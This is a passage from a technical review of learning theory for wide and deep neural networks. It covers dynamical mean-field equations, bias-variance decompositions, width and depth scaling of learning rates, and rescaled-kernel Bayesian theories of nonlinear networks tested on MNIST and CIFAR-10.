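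*Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions*, a review by Bordelon and Pehlevan (2026), uses the cavity method to explain why these functions are enough. The method adds one unit to a system that already has $N$. The new unit's connections are random and independent of everything the old units have done, so its total input from them is Gaussian, with a covariance given by a correlation function. The new unit also disturbs each old unit by an amount of order $1/\sqrt N$, and these disturbances return through the same connections. Each returning contribution contains the square of a connection, so the $N$ contributions don't cancel and instead add up to a response term of order one. In a large system the new unit is no different from the others, so its equation describes all of them.

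For the deep linear network, this gives one random process for a typical entry of each vector:

$$\begin{aligned}
v(t)&=\beta-r_0(t)-\sum_{s<t}\Bigl[\tfrac{1}{\gamma_0}R^g_1(t,s)+\eta\,C^g_1(t,s)\Bigr]h_0(s),\\
\Delta(t)&=u_\Delta(t)+\epsilon+\tfrac{1}{\alpha_0}\sum_{s<t}R^v(t,s)\,\Delta(s),\\
h_0(t)&=u_0(t)+\sum_{s\le t}R^\Delta(t,s)\,v(s),\\
h_\ell(t)&=u_\ell(t)+c_\ell\sum_{s\le t}R^h_{\ell-1}(t,s)\,g_\ell(s)+\eta\gamma_0\sum_{s<t}C^h_{\ell-1}(t,s)\,g_\ell(s),\\
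g_\ell(t)&=r_\ell(t)+\sum_{s<t}\Bigl[R^g_{\ell+1}(t,s)+\eta\gamma_0C^g_{\ell+1}(t,s)\Bigr]h_\ell(s)\quad(\ell<L).
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\beta$ is an entry of $\sqrt{N_0}\,\bar\theta$, $\epsilon$ is the label noise, $c_1=1/(\kappa\gamma_0)$ and every other $c_\ell$ is 1. The readout follows $g_L(t)=a(0)+\eta\gamma_0\sum_{s<t}h_L(s)$. The $u$ and $r$ variables are Gaussian noise with these covariances:

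| Noise | Covariance between two times |
|---|---|
| $u_\ell$ and $r_\ell$, for $\ell\ge1$ | $C^h_{\ell-1}$ and $C^g_{\ell+1}$ |
| $r_0$ (random starting weights) | $C^g_1/(\kappa\gamma_0^2)$ |
| $u_0$ (limited data) | $C^\Delta/\alpha_0$ |
| $u_\Delta$ | $C^v$ |

The response functions are derivatives with respect to this noise: $R^h_\ell=\partial h_\ell(t)/\partial r_\ell(s)$, $R^g_\ell=\partial g_\ell(t)/\partial u_\ell(s)$, $R^v=\partial v(t)/\partial u_0(s)$ and $R^\Delta=\partial\Delta(t)/\partial u_\Delta(s)$. The correlation functions are averages over the noise. The equations are therefore closed, and one can solve them step by step because each step requires only quantities already known.

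A second derivation averages the probability of whole training trajectories over the weights and data, then uses a saddle point. The probabilities of all trajectories already sum to one, so there is no log partition function to average and no need for replicas.

$N$ and $P$ enter the equations only through $\kappa$ and $\alpha_0$. Solving the equations for $n$ steps takes memory that grows as $Ln^2$ and computing time that grows as $Ln^3$. Simulating the network takes time of order $LN^2Pn$, so the theory saves the most computation for large networks and short training.

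### Three sources of error

Define $M(t,s)=-\partial v(t)/\partial r_0(s)$. Bordelon and Pehlevan split the test loss, apart from label noise, into three parts:

$$\underbrace{\sum_{s,s'}M(t,s)M(t,s')}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{\kappa\gamma_0^2}\sum_{s,s'}M(t,s)M(t,s')\,C^g_1(s,s')}_{\text{limited-width variance}}+\underbrace{\frac1{\alpha_0}\sum_{s,s'}R^v(t,s)R^v(t,s')\,C^\Delta(s,s')}_{\text{limited-data variance}} .$$

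After one training step in a network with one hidden layer, $M(1,1)=1$, $M(1,0)=R^v(1,0)=-A$, and the bias is $(1-A)^2$. The table gives the values for $\gamma_0=1$, $\eta=0.1$ and no label noise. The test loss starts at 2 for $\kappa=1$ and at 1.1 for $\kappa=10$.

| $\kappa$ | $\alpha_0$ | Bias | Width variance | Data variance | Test loss | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unlimited | 0.656 | 0.524 | 0 | 1.180 | 1.180 |
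| 1 | 2 | 0.656 | 0.534 | 0.036 | 1.226 | 0.956 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.656 | 0.564 | 0.144 | 1.365 | 0.498 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.642 | 0.066 | 0.087 | 0.795 | 0.268 |

Here, "bias" means the error that remains after averaging the predictions over both starting weights and datasets, whereas the squared bias in the posterior calculations kept the dataset fixed. For linear regression with noiseless labels and $\alpha_0=0.5$, that squared bias was 0.5. In their review, Bordelon and Pehlevan divide this 0.5 into a bias of $(1-\alpha_0)^2=0.25$ and a data variance of 0.25. In a deep network the bias also depends on width and data, because both affect $M$, so averaging many small networks doesn't reproduce a large one.

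### Reused data and fresh batches

The training loss in the table is lower than the test loss because each training example contributed to the update. After one step, the error on a training example contains the term $-(A/\alpha_0)\Delta(0)$, which the error on an unseen example doesn't have. At $\alpha_0=0.5$, this term removes 38% of the training example's initial error.

This also affects the next update. With reused data, $h_0(1)=u_0(1)+v(1)-0.38\,v(0)$, so the gradient underestimates how much remains to be learned. If every step uses a fresh batch of $B$ examples, the $v(0)$ term is absent, and the noise $u_0$ is independent across steps with variance $C^\Delta(t,t)/\alpha_B$, where $\alpha_B=B/N_0$.

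Bordelon and Pehlevan compare training on reused data with training on fresh batches in networks with four hidden layers. With reused data, smaller datasets are faster to fit, and long training can produce the familiar peak in test error as $\alpha_0$ increases. With fresh batches and $\kappa=0.5$, smaller batches slow learning but cause no permanent error, as long as training remains stable. Widening the network removes an initial rise in the test loss.

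### Width and the learning rate

Width has opposite effects under the two scalings. Under the mean-field scaling, the random initial function has variance $1/(\kappa\gamma_0^2)$ and the response term in the first layer is proportional to $1/(\kappa\gamma_0)$. Both shrink as the network gets wider, while the feature-learning terms, which are proportional to $\eta\gamma_0$, stay the same size. So in Bordelon and Pehlevan's calculations for four hidden layers, wider networks learn faster throughout training.

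Under the standard scaling, $\kappa\gamma_0^2=1$, so the initial function has the same variance at every width. The feature-learning terms shrink as $1/\sqrt\kappa$, and at infinite width the network trains like a linear model with a fixed kernel. Wider networks can then train more slowly because they lose the speedup from growing weights.

The same difference affects the choice of learning rate. If the best learning rate doesn't depend on width, engineers can tune it on a small network and reuse it on a large one, which is called learning-rate transfer. Bordelon and Pehlevan find that the best $\eta$ stays nearly constant under the mean-field scaling but rises with width under the standard one, as earlier experiments on other networks had found.

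A rough argument for very rich training explains the shift. To fit the teacher, the product of the strengths of the $L+1$ weight matrices must be about $\gamma_0$, so each strength is about $\gamma_0^{1/(L+1)}$. The tangent kernel scales as the product of the squares of $L$ of these strengths, and the largest stable learning rate is inversely proportional to the kernel. With $\gamma_0\propto1/\sqrt\kappa$, this rate grows as $\kappa^{L/(L+1)}$. With four hidden layers, a network ten times as wide could be trained with a learning rate about six times as large. (Bordelon and Pehlevan give the exponent as $1-1/L$, which agrees if $L$ counts weight matrices.) In the lazy regime, the largest stable rate is nearly independent of width under both scalings.

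### Depth and residual branches

To study very deep networks, Bordelon and Pehlevan add residual connections, so that each layer passes on its input plus a new contribution. Each factor $W_\ell/\sqrt N$ above the first layer becomes $I+bW_\ell/\sqrt N$, where $b$ scales the new contribution.

At the start of training, every such layer multiplies the squared length of a signal by about $1+b^2$. With $b=1$, twenty layers multiply it by about a million. With $b=b_0/\sqrt L$, the total factor over $L$ layers tends to $e^{b_0^2}$ as $L$ grows, which is 4.8 for $b_0=1.25$. In simulations, the best learning rate changed by several orders of magnitude with depth when $b=1$ but barely changed when $b=1.25/\sqrt L$, in agreement with the theory.

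Residual connections make the theory require more computation, because the same signal runs through all the layers and responses must be calculated between every pair of them. With the factor $1/\sqrt L$, the equations have a limit at infinite depth, in which the signal changes continuously from layer to layer, driven by random noise and a feature-learning term. The limit is the same whether the depth or the other sizes go to infinity first.

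### Faster learning on power-law data

Bordelon and Pehlevan also consider inputs whose variances fall as a power law, as they often do in real data. The variance along direction $k$ is proportional to $k^{-p}$, and that direction contributes an amount proportional to $k^{-p\zeta-1}$ to the variance of the teacher's output. When $\zeta$ is small, much of the task depends on directions in which the inputs hardly vary.

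A lazy network's loss falls as $t^{-\zeta}$. In a very wide network that learns features, it falls as

$$t^{-2\zeta/(1+\zeta)}\quad\text{for }\zeta<1,$$

and as $t^{-\zeta}$ for easier tasks. At $\zeta=0.5$, reducing the loss a hundredfold takes 10,000 times as long in the lazy network but only 1,000 times as long in the other.

In a network with one hidden layer, the exponent comes from the growth of the tangent kernel. Let $\tau$ be the time a lazy network would need to reach the point that this network reaches at time $t$. At time $t$, the network has learned the directions with variance above about $1/\tau$, and if $\zeta<1$, the squared length of its $\theta$ has grown as $\tau^{1-\zeta}$. The tangent kernel grows in proportion to the length of $\theta$, so $d\tau/dt\propto\tau^{(1-\zeta)/2}$ and $\tau\propto t^{2/(1+\zeta)}$. If $\zeta>1$, the length converges, so the speed-up is only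 a constant factor.

Bordelon and Pehlevan obtain the same exponent for deeper networks with a scaling argument that assumes small $\gamma_0$, and their simulations agree with the prediction. The theory is only approximate for data of this kind, though they find it fairly accurate once the width and the batch size reach about 16. Networks of finite width eventually fall behind the infinite-width curve.

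### The hidden layers after one step

Dynamical mean-field theory gives the features only through equations that one has to solve numerically. The single gradient step that Bhandarkar and Hanin study has a closed formula. With $\gamma_0=1$, and with the width going to infinity before the data, the step changes the kernel of layer $\ell$ from $K_0$ to

$$K_0+\frac{\eta^2d_\ell}{P^2}\,K_0\,yy^\top K_0,\qquad d_\ell=1^2+2^2+\dots+\ell^2 .$$

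The new term has rank one, like the label term in the posterior's kernel, but its pattern is $K_0y$ instead of $y$. Each example's entry in $K_0y$ is an average of all the labels, weighted by that example's similarity to the others.

The coefficient $d_\ell$ is 1 in the first hidden layer, 5 in the second and 385 in the tenth. Changes to the earlier layers add up in the forward pass, and they pass through the same random matrices that carried the backward signals, which produces response terms. Bhandarkar and Hanin checked the formula on networks with ten hidden layers, 30 input dimensions and 10 examples, using 50 random starts at each width. Both the pattern and the coefficients matched at large widths, up to 5,000.

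When $P$ and $N_0$ then grow in proportion, the step affects predictions only if $\eta^2d_\ell/N_0$ stays of order one. With 1,000 input dimensions, this quantity equals 1 at $\eta\approx32$ for the first hidden layer and at $\eta\approx1.6$ for the tenth.

Learned features can beat ordinary ridge regression at a lower signal-to-noise ratio when the inputs vary more along the direction that matters for the task. For very large variance, this threshold falls to $\alpha_0^2/(1-\alpha_0)^2$, which is 0.06 at $\alpha_0=0.2$ and 1 at $\alpha_0=0.5$. The best predictor with learned features has a stronger ridge penalty than the best one without them. The penalty suppresses the directions with little variance, and the learned features compensate for the shrinkage it causes along the others. Bhandarkar and Hanin leave open whether these effects of the first step predict how well a network generalises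 after long training.

### Does long training reach the posterior?

Bordelon and Pehlevan's theory describes training for a fixed number of steps as the network grows, whereas the posterior describes equilibrium. The two approaches are easy to connect when only one layer is trained. For kernel regression, they show in their review that the long-time limit of the dynamical equations gives the known error of the final predictor.

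With a frozen random hidden layer, the training dynamics depend on the product of two random matrices, one from the weights and one from the data. This product isn't symmetric, so the test loss can rise during training even when the labels contain no noise. At $P=N$, the test loss can grow without limit.

For a fully trained network with $\alpha_0<1$, a direct argument shows how much the endpoint can differ from the posterior. As in a single linear neuron, the part of $W_1$ that acts outside the span of the training inputs keeps its random starting values. The training errors don't depend on this part, so it remains independent of everything the network learns. If training reaches zero error, the predictions at a new input $x$ therefore have

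$$\text{mean}=\theta_*^\top x,\qquad\text{variance}=V_{\mathrm{GD}}\frac{\|x_\perp\|^2}{N_0},\qquad V_{\mathrm{GD}}=\frac{C^g_1(\infty,\infty)}{\kappa\gamma_0^2}.$$

At zero temperature, the posterior has the same mean and the same form of variance, so it can differ only in the number $V=\sigma^2u_0^L$, which replaces $V_{\mathrm{GD}}$.

With one hidden layer, the standard scaling and $\sigma=1$, both numbers equal the average squared readout weight after training. At small load we can compare them. Under gradient flow on the loss $\frac12\sum_\mu\Delta_\mu^2$, the squared length of the readout changes at the rate $2\sum_\mu\Delta_\mu f(x^\mu)$. Integrating this with the nearly constant kernel $2K_0$, and averaging over the random initial outputs, gives

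$$V_{\mathrm{GD}}\approx1+\frac\alpha2(r_0-1),\qquad\text{compared with}\qquad V\approx1+\alpha(r_0-1)$$

for the posterior. Gradient flow moves the scale in the same direction but only half as far. For $\alpha=0.1$ and $r_0=0.25$, the values are about 0.96 and 0.93. This agrees with Li and Sompolinsky's observation that width affects networks trained by gradient descent in the direction their theory predicts, without matching it exactly.

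At larger loads, $V_{\mathrm{GD}}$ has to be computed from the dynamical equations. Bordelon and Pehlevan don't compare their long-time solution with the posterior. Under the mean-field scaling, $V_{\mathrm{GD}}$ falls roughly as $1/\kappa$ in wide networks, so the networks' predictions approach the minimum-norm interpolant regardless of the starting weights. When $\alpha_0>1$ and the hidden layers are wide enough, gradient descent and the zero-temperature posterior both give the least-squares solution.

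## How far do the results carry over to nonlinear networks?

The single-output theory of deep linear networks also predicts the errors of many nonlinear networks when the kernel of an infinitely wide nonlinear network of the same depth replaces the linear kernel $\sigma^{2L}K_0$. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, and the approximation is inaccurate for some deep networks with several training examples per hidden unit.

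### Replacing the kernel

Let $\varphi$ be the function that each hidden unit applies to its summed input. In an infinitely wide network, each layer turns the kernel $K$ of the layer below into

$$\Theta(K)_{\mu\nu}=\sigma^2\,\bigl\langle\varphi(h^\mu)\,\varphi(h^\nu)\bigr\rangle ,$$

where $h^\mu$ and $h^\nu$ are Gaussian variables with mean zero and covariances given by $K$. Repeating this step for $L$ layers, starting from $K_0$, gives $\Theta^L(K_0)$. For linear units this is just $\sigma^{2L}K_0$.

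Li and Sompolinsky put this kernel into their zero-temperature equation for networks of ReLU units. With $q=u_0/\sigma^2$, which equals 1 at infinite width, the equation reads

$$1-q=\alpha\Bigl(1-\frac{s}{q^L}\Bigr),\qquad s=\frac1P\,y^\top\,\Theta^L(K_0)^{-1}\,y .$$

The mean prediction is the same as at infinite width, and the variance is $q^L$ times its infinite-width value. Narrower networks should therefore have lower error when $s<1$.

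ReLU units suit this replacement because, as in a linear layer, multiplying their input by a positive number multiplies their output by the same number. But integrating out even one layer is hard when trained weights feed into nonlinear units, so Li and Sompolinsky proposed the equation as a guess and tested it in simulations.

The theory was more accurate than they expected. They tested networks with one hidden layer on a noisy linear teacher and on telling handwritten zeros from ones. The test error fell with width for small $\sigma$, rose with width for large $\sigma$, and stayed close to the theory's predictions even at $\alpha\approx10$. The agreement also held for $\alpha_0>1$, where a linear network could not have fitted the labels.

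The theory fails when the network can barely fit its data. With one hidden layer, this happens at about $P=NN_0$, when there are as many examples as first-layer weights. For 1,000 examples with 50 input dimensions, the critical width is about 20 units. In simulations, the test error peaked near this width. The theory predicts no peak, because $q$ only rises or only falls with width. Its predictions matched the simulations only for wider networks.

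Depth also limits the predictions, which were reasonably accurate for one to about five hidden layers but failed in deeper networks. Li and Sompolinsky expected this because the infinite-width kernel gradually loses information about the inputs. For ReLU units, two perpendicular inputs have a similarity (the cosine of the angle between their hidden responses) of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.74 after five, and it approaches 1 as depth increases. A finite network can adapt to keep such inputs apart, but a scalar factor can't describe this because it leaves all the similarities unchanged.

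### The Gaussian step for one hidden layer

Pacelli, Ariosto and colleagues (2022), in *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks*, derived the one-hidden-layer equation for general activation functions. Their starting point is the same as in the linear derivation, an auxiliary vector $t$ with one entry per example. Once the readout weights are gone, the $N$ hidden units contribute identical factors, and each factor depends on the weights only through

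$$g=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt N}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}t_\mu\,\varphi(h^\mu).$$

Under the prior, the $h^\mu$ of one unit are jointly Gaussian with covariance $K_0$. If $\varphi$ is linear, $g$ is a sum of these Gaussians, so it is exactly Gaussian. Otherwise, $g$ is a sum of $P$ dependent non-Gaussian terms. Pacelli and colleagues still treat it as Gaussian and justify this by the Breuer–Major theorem, a central limit theorem for functions of correlated Gaussian variables that applies when the correlations are weak enough.

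If $\varphi$ averages to zero, $g$ has mean zero and variance $Q=\frac1N t^\top\Theta(K_0)\,t$. Averaging $e^{-g^2/2}$ over it gives $(1+Q)^{-1/2}$ for each unit, so the average over the whole hidden layer is

$$\Bigl(1+\frac1N\,t^\top\Theta(K_0)\,t\Bigr)^{-N/2}.$$

From here on, the calculation matches the linear one. $Q$ becomes an integration variable, and a second variable $q$ enforces its definition. The integral over $t$ is then Gaussian, which leaves $Z=\int dQ\,dq\,e^{-\frac N2S}$ with

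$$S=-Qq+\log(1+Q)+\frac1N\log\det\Bigl[I+\frac qT\,\Theta(K_0)\Bigr]+\frac1N\,y^\top\bigl[TI+q\,\Theta(K_0)\bigr]^{-1}y .$$

Physicists call $S$ an effective action. Its saddle point determines both order parameters. The derivative with respect to $Q$ gives $q=1/(1+Q)$, and at zero temperature the derivative with respect to $q$ then gives

$$q=\tfrac12\Bigl[1-\alpha+\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2+4\alpha s}\Bigr].$$

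This is the solution of Li and Sompolinsky's equation for $L=1$. The effective kernel is $q\,\Theta(K_0)$, so training still only rescales the infinite-width kernel.

Pacelli and colleagues conjecture that the result is exact in the proportional limit, although the theorem doesn't fully cover this case. For random Gaussian inputs and common activations such as ReLU, its conditions hold only if $P$ grows no faster than $\sqrt{N_0}$, which is 28 for 784 input dimensions. They think this condition is far too strict. Linear units violate it too, yet the result is exact for them at any $\alpha_0$, and a direct calculation for a quadratic activation also works at finite $\alpha_0$. The derivation also assumes that vectors $t$ for which $g$ isn't Gaussian contribute negligibly to the integral. For example, $g$ isn't Gaussian if only one entry of $t$ is nonzero, because it then contains a single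 term.

### The link to Student's t

The expression $(1+\frac1Nt^\top\Theta(K_0)t)^{-N/2}$ becomes a Gaussian function of $t$ as the width goes to infinity with the training set fixed. At finite load, it has the form of Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. Pacelli and colleagues therefore propose describing networks in the proportional limit with Student's t processes instead of Gaussian processes. They also note that other researchers had found the same criterion, $s<1$, for a Student's t process to have a smaller variance than a Gaussian process with the same kernel.

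However, this is the distribution of the auxiliary vector $t$, not of the network's outputs. The expression is the Fourier transform of the outputs' prior distribution. That prior is the same kind of Gaussian scale mixture as in a linear network with one hidden layer, and its tails fall off exponentially, whereas a Student's t distribution has power-law tails.

### Tests on images

Pacelli and colleagues tested the formula on networks of erf units, whose output is an S-shaped function of their input. The tasks were to separate cars from planes in greyscale CIFAR-10 images and zeros from ones in MNIST. They sampled the posterior by Langevin dynamics at $T=0.001$ and averaged the test error over 450 samples, taken 10,000 steps apart. The measured errors followed the predicted curves over a range of widths and training set sizes, with small mismatches. As predicted, the error rose with width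 when $s<1$ and fell when $s>1$.

They also tested two predictions about the prior variance of the readout weights. At zero temperature, lowering the prior variance reduces the variance of the network's outputs without changing their mean, so the error should fall at every width. When the prior variance is very small, the outputs have little variance left, so the error should no longer depend on the width. Both predictions held in simulations with 3,000 CIFAR-10 images and with 500 MNIST images.

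### Why the deep version lacked a justification

Pacelli and colleagues extended the derivation to more layers by working forward from the input. In the first hidden layer, the summed inputs to the units are exactly Gaussian under the prior, and different units are independent. Neither is true in the second layer, because all its units receive the same random responses from the first. The extension therefore makes two further approximations, treating the sum $g$ as Gaussian there as well and neglecting correlations between units. Baglioni and colleagues write that neither this work nor Li and Sompolinsky's gave a convincing argument that a few scalars are enough when $L>1$.

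The extended theory also places the scalars differently. It computes each layer's kernel by applying $\Theta$ to the already rescaled kernel of the layer below and multiplying the result by $q_l$, so later nonlinearities act on the factors from earlier layers. ReLU layers preserve these factors, which recovers Li and Sompolinsky's equation. But if $\varphi$ outputs only the sign of its input, the factors from all layers except the last disappear.

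ReLU units raise another problem, because their average output is not zero. Pacelli and colleagues calculated the additional terms this produces and concluded that Li and Sompolinsky's theory needed correcting. Baglioni and colleagues argue that the correction vanishes in the proportional limit, because the nonzero mean gives the kernel one very large eigenvalue, of order $P$, which suppresses the vectors $t$ for which the mean would matter. They found small differences between the corrected and uncorrected theories only at about 50 examples.

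### The equivalent Wishart ansatz

Baglioni and colleagues study deep networks through the random kernels of the hidden layers. In a linear network, each layer's kernel follows a Wishart distribution exactly, given the layer below. The ratio of $t^\top K_lt$ to its mean therefore has the same distribution for every fixed vector $t$, so a scalar can replace each layer.

In a nonlinear network, the kernel is an average of products of the responses $\varphi(h)$, which aren't Gaussian. The mean of the top kernel is still $\Theta(K_{L-1})$, but its fluctuations have no simple distribution. The equivalent Wishart ansatz is the assumption that these fluctuations nevertheless act like those of a Wishart matrix. The same assumption covers the fluctuations that each lower layer causes in the top kernel. The layers then drop out one by one, from the top down:

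$$t^\top K_Lt\;\to\;q_L\,t^\top\Theta(K_{L-1})\,t\;\to\;\cdots\;\to\;q_L\cdots q_1\;t^\top\Theta^L(K_0)\,t .$$

Under the prior, the $q_l$ are independent averages of $N$ squared Gaussians. For a single output, at most $L$ scalars therefore describe the trained network, and the effective kernel is $q_1\cdots q_L\,\Theta^L(K_0)$. If all layers have the same width, the $q_l$ are equal in the limit and satisfy the equation from the beginning of this section. So Li and Sompolinsky's guess for ReLU follows from a broader assumption about any activation function. With several outputs, the scalars become matrices, as in the linear theory.

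The ansatz is weaker than assuming that the kernel is a Wishart matrix, because it only requires the ratio above to behave correctly for the vectors $t$ that dominate the partition function. It also differs from treating the units' summed inputs as Gaussian, which would give the infinite-width theory with $q=1$.

### Testing the prior far from its peak

Training moves the $q_l$ far from their prior mean of 1, so a test of the ansatz has to examine values that random networks almost never produce. For large $N$, the ansatz predicts that the probability density of the product $\mathcal Q=q_1\cdots q_L$ falls as

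$$\exp\Bigl[-\frac{NL}{2}\bigl(\mathcal Q^{1/L}-1-\ln\mathcal Q^{1/L}\bigr)\Bigr].$$

A Gaussian with the same variance gives very different values in the tails. With one hidden layer of 200 units, it makes $\mathcal Q=0.5$ about 900 times too likely.

Baglioni and colleagues measured this probability in networks with random weights. Plain sampling would have taken exponentially many networks, so they sampled from a series of distributions that favour increasingly unusual values of $\mathcal Q$ and corrected for the bias. They used up to 500 inputs at $\alpha=1$, from CIFAR-10, MNIST and Gaussian data. The measured curves were lopsided, as predicted, and far from the Gaussian approximation. For erf networks with three and five layers on the image data, large values of $\mathcal Q$ were slightly rarer than predicted. For ReLU networks of those depths, both large and small values were more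 common than predicted, and the discrepancy was larger. The mismatch grew with depth in both cases.

### How well the theory fits trained networks

The main experiments sampled trained networks with 200 units per layer at $T=0.1$. Baglioni and colleagues varied the depth and the number of examples and compared two sampling algorithms. They report the fit as

$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{sum of squared relative errors of the new theory}}{\text{sum of squared relative errors of the infinite-width theory}} .$$

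This differs from the usual $R^2$, which compares a model with the average of the data. A value of 0.95 means that the theory's typical relative error is $\sqrt{0.05} \approx 22\%$ of the infinite-width theory's. The last column of the table gives this ratio for the test error.

| Units | Data | $R^2$, training error | $R^2$, test error | Remaining share of the infinite-width theory's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
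| erf | MNIST | 0.993 | 0.999 | 3% |
| erf | CIFAR-10 | 0.982 | 0.955 | 21% |
| ReLU | random Gaussian inputs | 0.992 | 0.914 | 29% |

In the ReLU experiments, the finite-width and infinite-width curves cross at about three layers, and the simulations follow the finite-width curve. A first-order correction in $1/N$ can't produce the crossing, because it is proportional to $L\alpha$ and so has the same sign at every depth.

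The theory also worked for classifiers with ten outputs. With 500 clothing images from the FashionMNIST dataset and 250 units per layer, going from one to five hidden layers raised training accuracy from 93% to over 99% and lowered test accuracy from 75% to 73.5%. The theory reproduced both trends.

In convolutional networks, matrices over positions replace the scalars, as in the linear case. In deep networks, these matrices can reweight whole paths through the layers, so finite width changes the mean prediction for individual images. At four examples per channel, the theory predicted much of this change in networks with one output. It overestimated many of the changes in a ten-class network.

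### Two kinds of failure

The first kind develops gradually. On Gaussian inputs at $\alpha=2.5$, the theory is very accurate for one hidden layer, but its predictions for ReLU networks diverge from the simulations beyond three layers. Predictions for Erf networks also diverge, though the test error stays within 5–8% of the predicted value. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the theory remained accurate at the same $\alpha$ and similar depths. Errors that accumulate across layers would explain the gradual divergence. Baglioni and colleagues cite a rigorous result for students that learn from random teacher networks, in which reducing the network one layer at a time gives an error bound proportional to $L/\sqrt N$.

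The second kind is abrupt. For ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 at $\alpha=2.5$ and $T=0.01$, the training and test errors drop suddenly once there are six or more hidden layers, while the theory predicts smooth curves. The drop gets sharper when $N$ and $P$ grow at a fixed ratio, so it isn't a small-network effect that would vanish in the proportional limit. Four sampling algorithms that explore the weights differently all gave the same result.

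In the sampling runs where the theory fails, a network first settles on a plateau where its errors fluctuate around constant values that match the theory, then moves to lower errors. With some algorithms, leaving the plateau took millions of steps. Baglioni and colleagues never saw a network return to it, so at these depths the theory seems to describe a metastable state, which lasts a long time but is not the true equilibrium. They know of no mechanism that explains it. The result weakens negative findings from shorter runs, because a network on the plateau looks as if it has reached equilibrium.

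With six layers and $\alpha=2.5$, the effective depth $LP/N$ is 15. *Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs* (2026) found that $LP/N$ also matters in networks with weakly nonlinear layers, but it doesn't cover ordinary ReLU networks, where the abrupt transition occurs.

### What the effective kernel leaves out

Networks with the mean-field scaling are a harder test because their hidden layers change substantially. Baglioni and colleagues trained ReLU networks with four hidden layers on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under both scalings. The mean-field networks had clearly lower test error, and the theory predicted their error well. Nearly all the improvement came from lower variance rather than lower bias.

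At a width of 4,000, the kernel of the top hidden layer had strong blocks for the two classes. The effective kernel had no such blocks and was 0.119 times the prior kernel. Similarly, in deep linear networks, the hidden kernels gain a label term while the effective kernel is only rescaled. So visible class structure in the hidden layers doesn't show that the network's mean predictions have improved.

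Theories that keep the full $P\times P$ kernel of every layer can describe changes in particular directions, which a scalar can't. But according to Baglioni and colleagues, earlier studies of this kind covered networks with two to four hidden layers, whereas their experiments go up to ten. They recommend their theory as the baseline for such work. If a theory of feature learning is compared only with the infinite-width prediction, it may look successful even though rescaling alone explains most of the improvement.

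### When linear regression is optimal

*Optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width* (Cui, Zdeborová and Krzakala, 2023) addresses how much any method could learn about a nonlinear function from a number of examples proportional to $N_0$. The inputs are Gaussian, and the function is a deep nonlinear teacher network with random weights and widths proportional to $N_0$. The learner knows the teacher's architecture but not its weights, so averaging the predictions of networks sampled from the posterior gives the lowest expected squared error that any algorithm can achieve.

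The calculation relies on Gaussian equivalence. In the proportional limit, a nonlinear layer has the same relevant statistics as a linear layer with added noise:

$$\varphi(h)\approx\kappa_1h+\kappa_*\xi,\qquad \kappa_1=\frac{\langle h\varphi(h)\rangle}{\langle h^2\rangle},\qquad \kappa_*^2=\langle\varphi(h)^2\rangle-\kappa_1^2\langle h^2\rangle ,$$

where $\xi$ is independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. The coefficient $\kappa_1$ gives the best linear fit to $\varphi$, and $\kappa_*^2$ is the variance left over. Mathematicians have proved such equivalences for one layer with suitable random weights. For learned weights, Cui and colleagues use the fact that weights sampled from the correct posterior have the same overall statistics as the teacher's. They state the deep version as a conjecture and support it with numerical evidence.

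The teacher then looks like a single linear neuron with noisy labels, although its output contains no noise. Ridge regression on the raw inputs achieves the optimal error if its penalty equals the noise-to-signal ratio of this equivalent neuron. Kernel regression can also achieve this error, but it sometimes needs a negative penalty because the nonlinear part of its kernel already acts as a positive one.

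If a teacher has one hidden layer of ReLU units, shifted so that their mean output is zero, and all variances are 1, then $\kappa_1^2=0.25$ and $\kappa_*^2=0.091$, so 27% of the variance of the teacher's output looks like noise. The lowest possible error is 60% of that output variance at $\alpha_0=1$, 34% at $\alpha_0=4$ and 29% at $\alpha_0=10$. It never falls below 27% while $P$ is proportional to $N_0$.

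In simulations with tanh teachers, neural networks about twice as wide as the teacher did no better than the optimum. For classification, logistic regression came within about 0.0001 of the lowest possible error rate.

The rescaled-kernel theory is consistent with this result. If the labels come from a network drawn from the prior, then $s=1$ in the limit, and therefore $q=1$ at any load, so finite width makes no difference. The result doesn't extend to every dataset, because real images aren't Gaussian and their labels don't come from random networks. But it shows that a nonlinear architecture and a nonlinear task are not enough to make hidden-layer learning useful.

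### Why quadratically many examples may be needed

A random teacher with $N$ hidden units has about $NN_0$ first-layer weights. If $N$ and $N_0$ grow together, this number grows as $N^2$, so with $P\propto N$ examples, the number of examples per weight goes to zero. A deep linear network does not have this problem because its weights combine into just $N_0$ numbers. In a nonlinear network, each hidden unit contributes separately to the function, so learning the function completely should take $P\propto N^2$ examples.

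The missing step is specialisation, in which individual hidden units of the student align with those of the teacher. Cui and colleagues conjecture that with $P\propto N_0$ the overlap between any student and teacher unit shrinks to zero, roughly as $1/\sqrt{N_0}$. If so, the student can learn the teacher's overall linear trend but not its separate units. Baglioni and colleagues report that recent work on random teachers finds specialisation only when the number of examples is quadratic.

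Cui and colleagues showed the difference in a small experiment. They used Adam to train a student network with 30 hidden units on data from a teacher with 30 inputs and 20 hidden units, which has 600 first-layer weights. When the number of examples was of order $N_0^2=900$, the student's error fell to about $10^{-5}$. Kernel regression, which can learn only a quadratic approximation from that much data, had an error about a thousand times larger, and ridge regression, which can learn only a linear one, did even worse. The result held for both ReLU and erf teachers, though networks this small are only a rough guide to a large-size limit.

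With this much data, Gaussian equivalence fails and the number of examples approaches the number of weights, so the theory needs different methods. Baglioni and colleagues suggest that quadratic scaling may also describe the pretraining of large vision and language models better than the proportional limit does.
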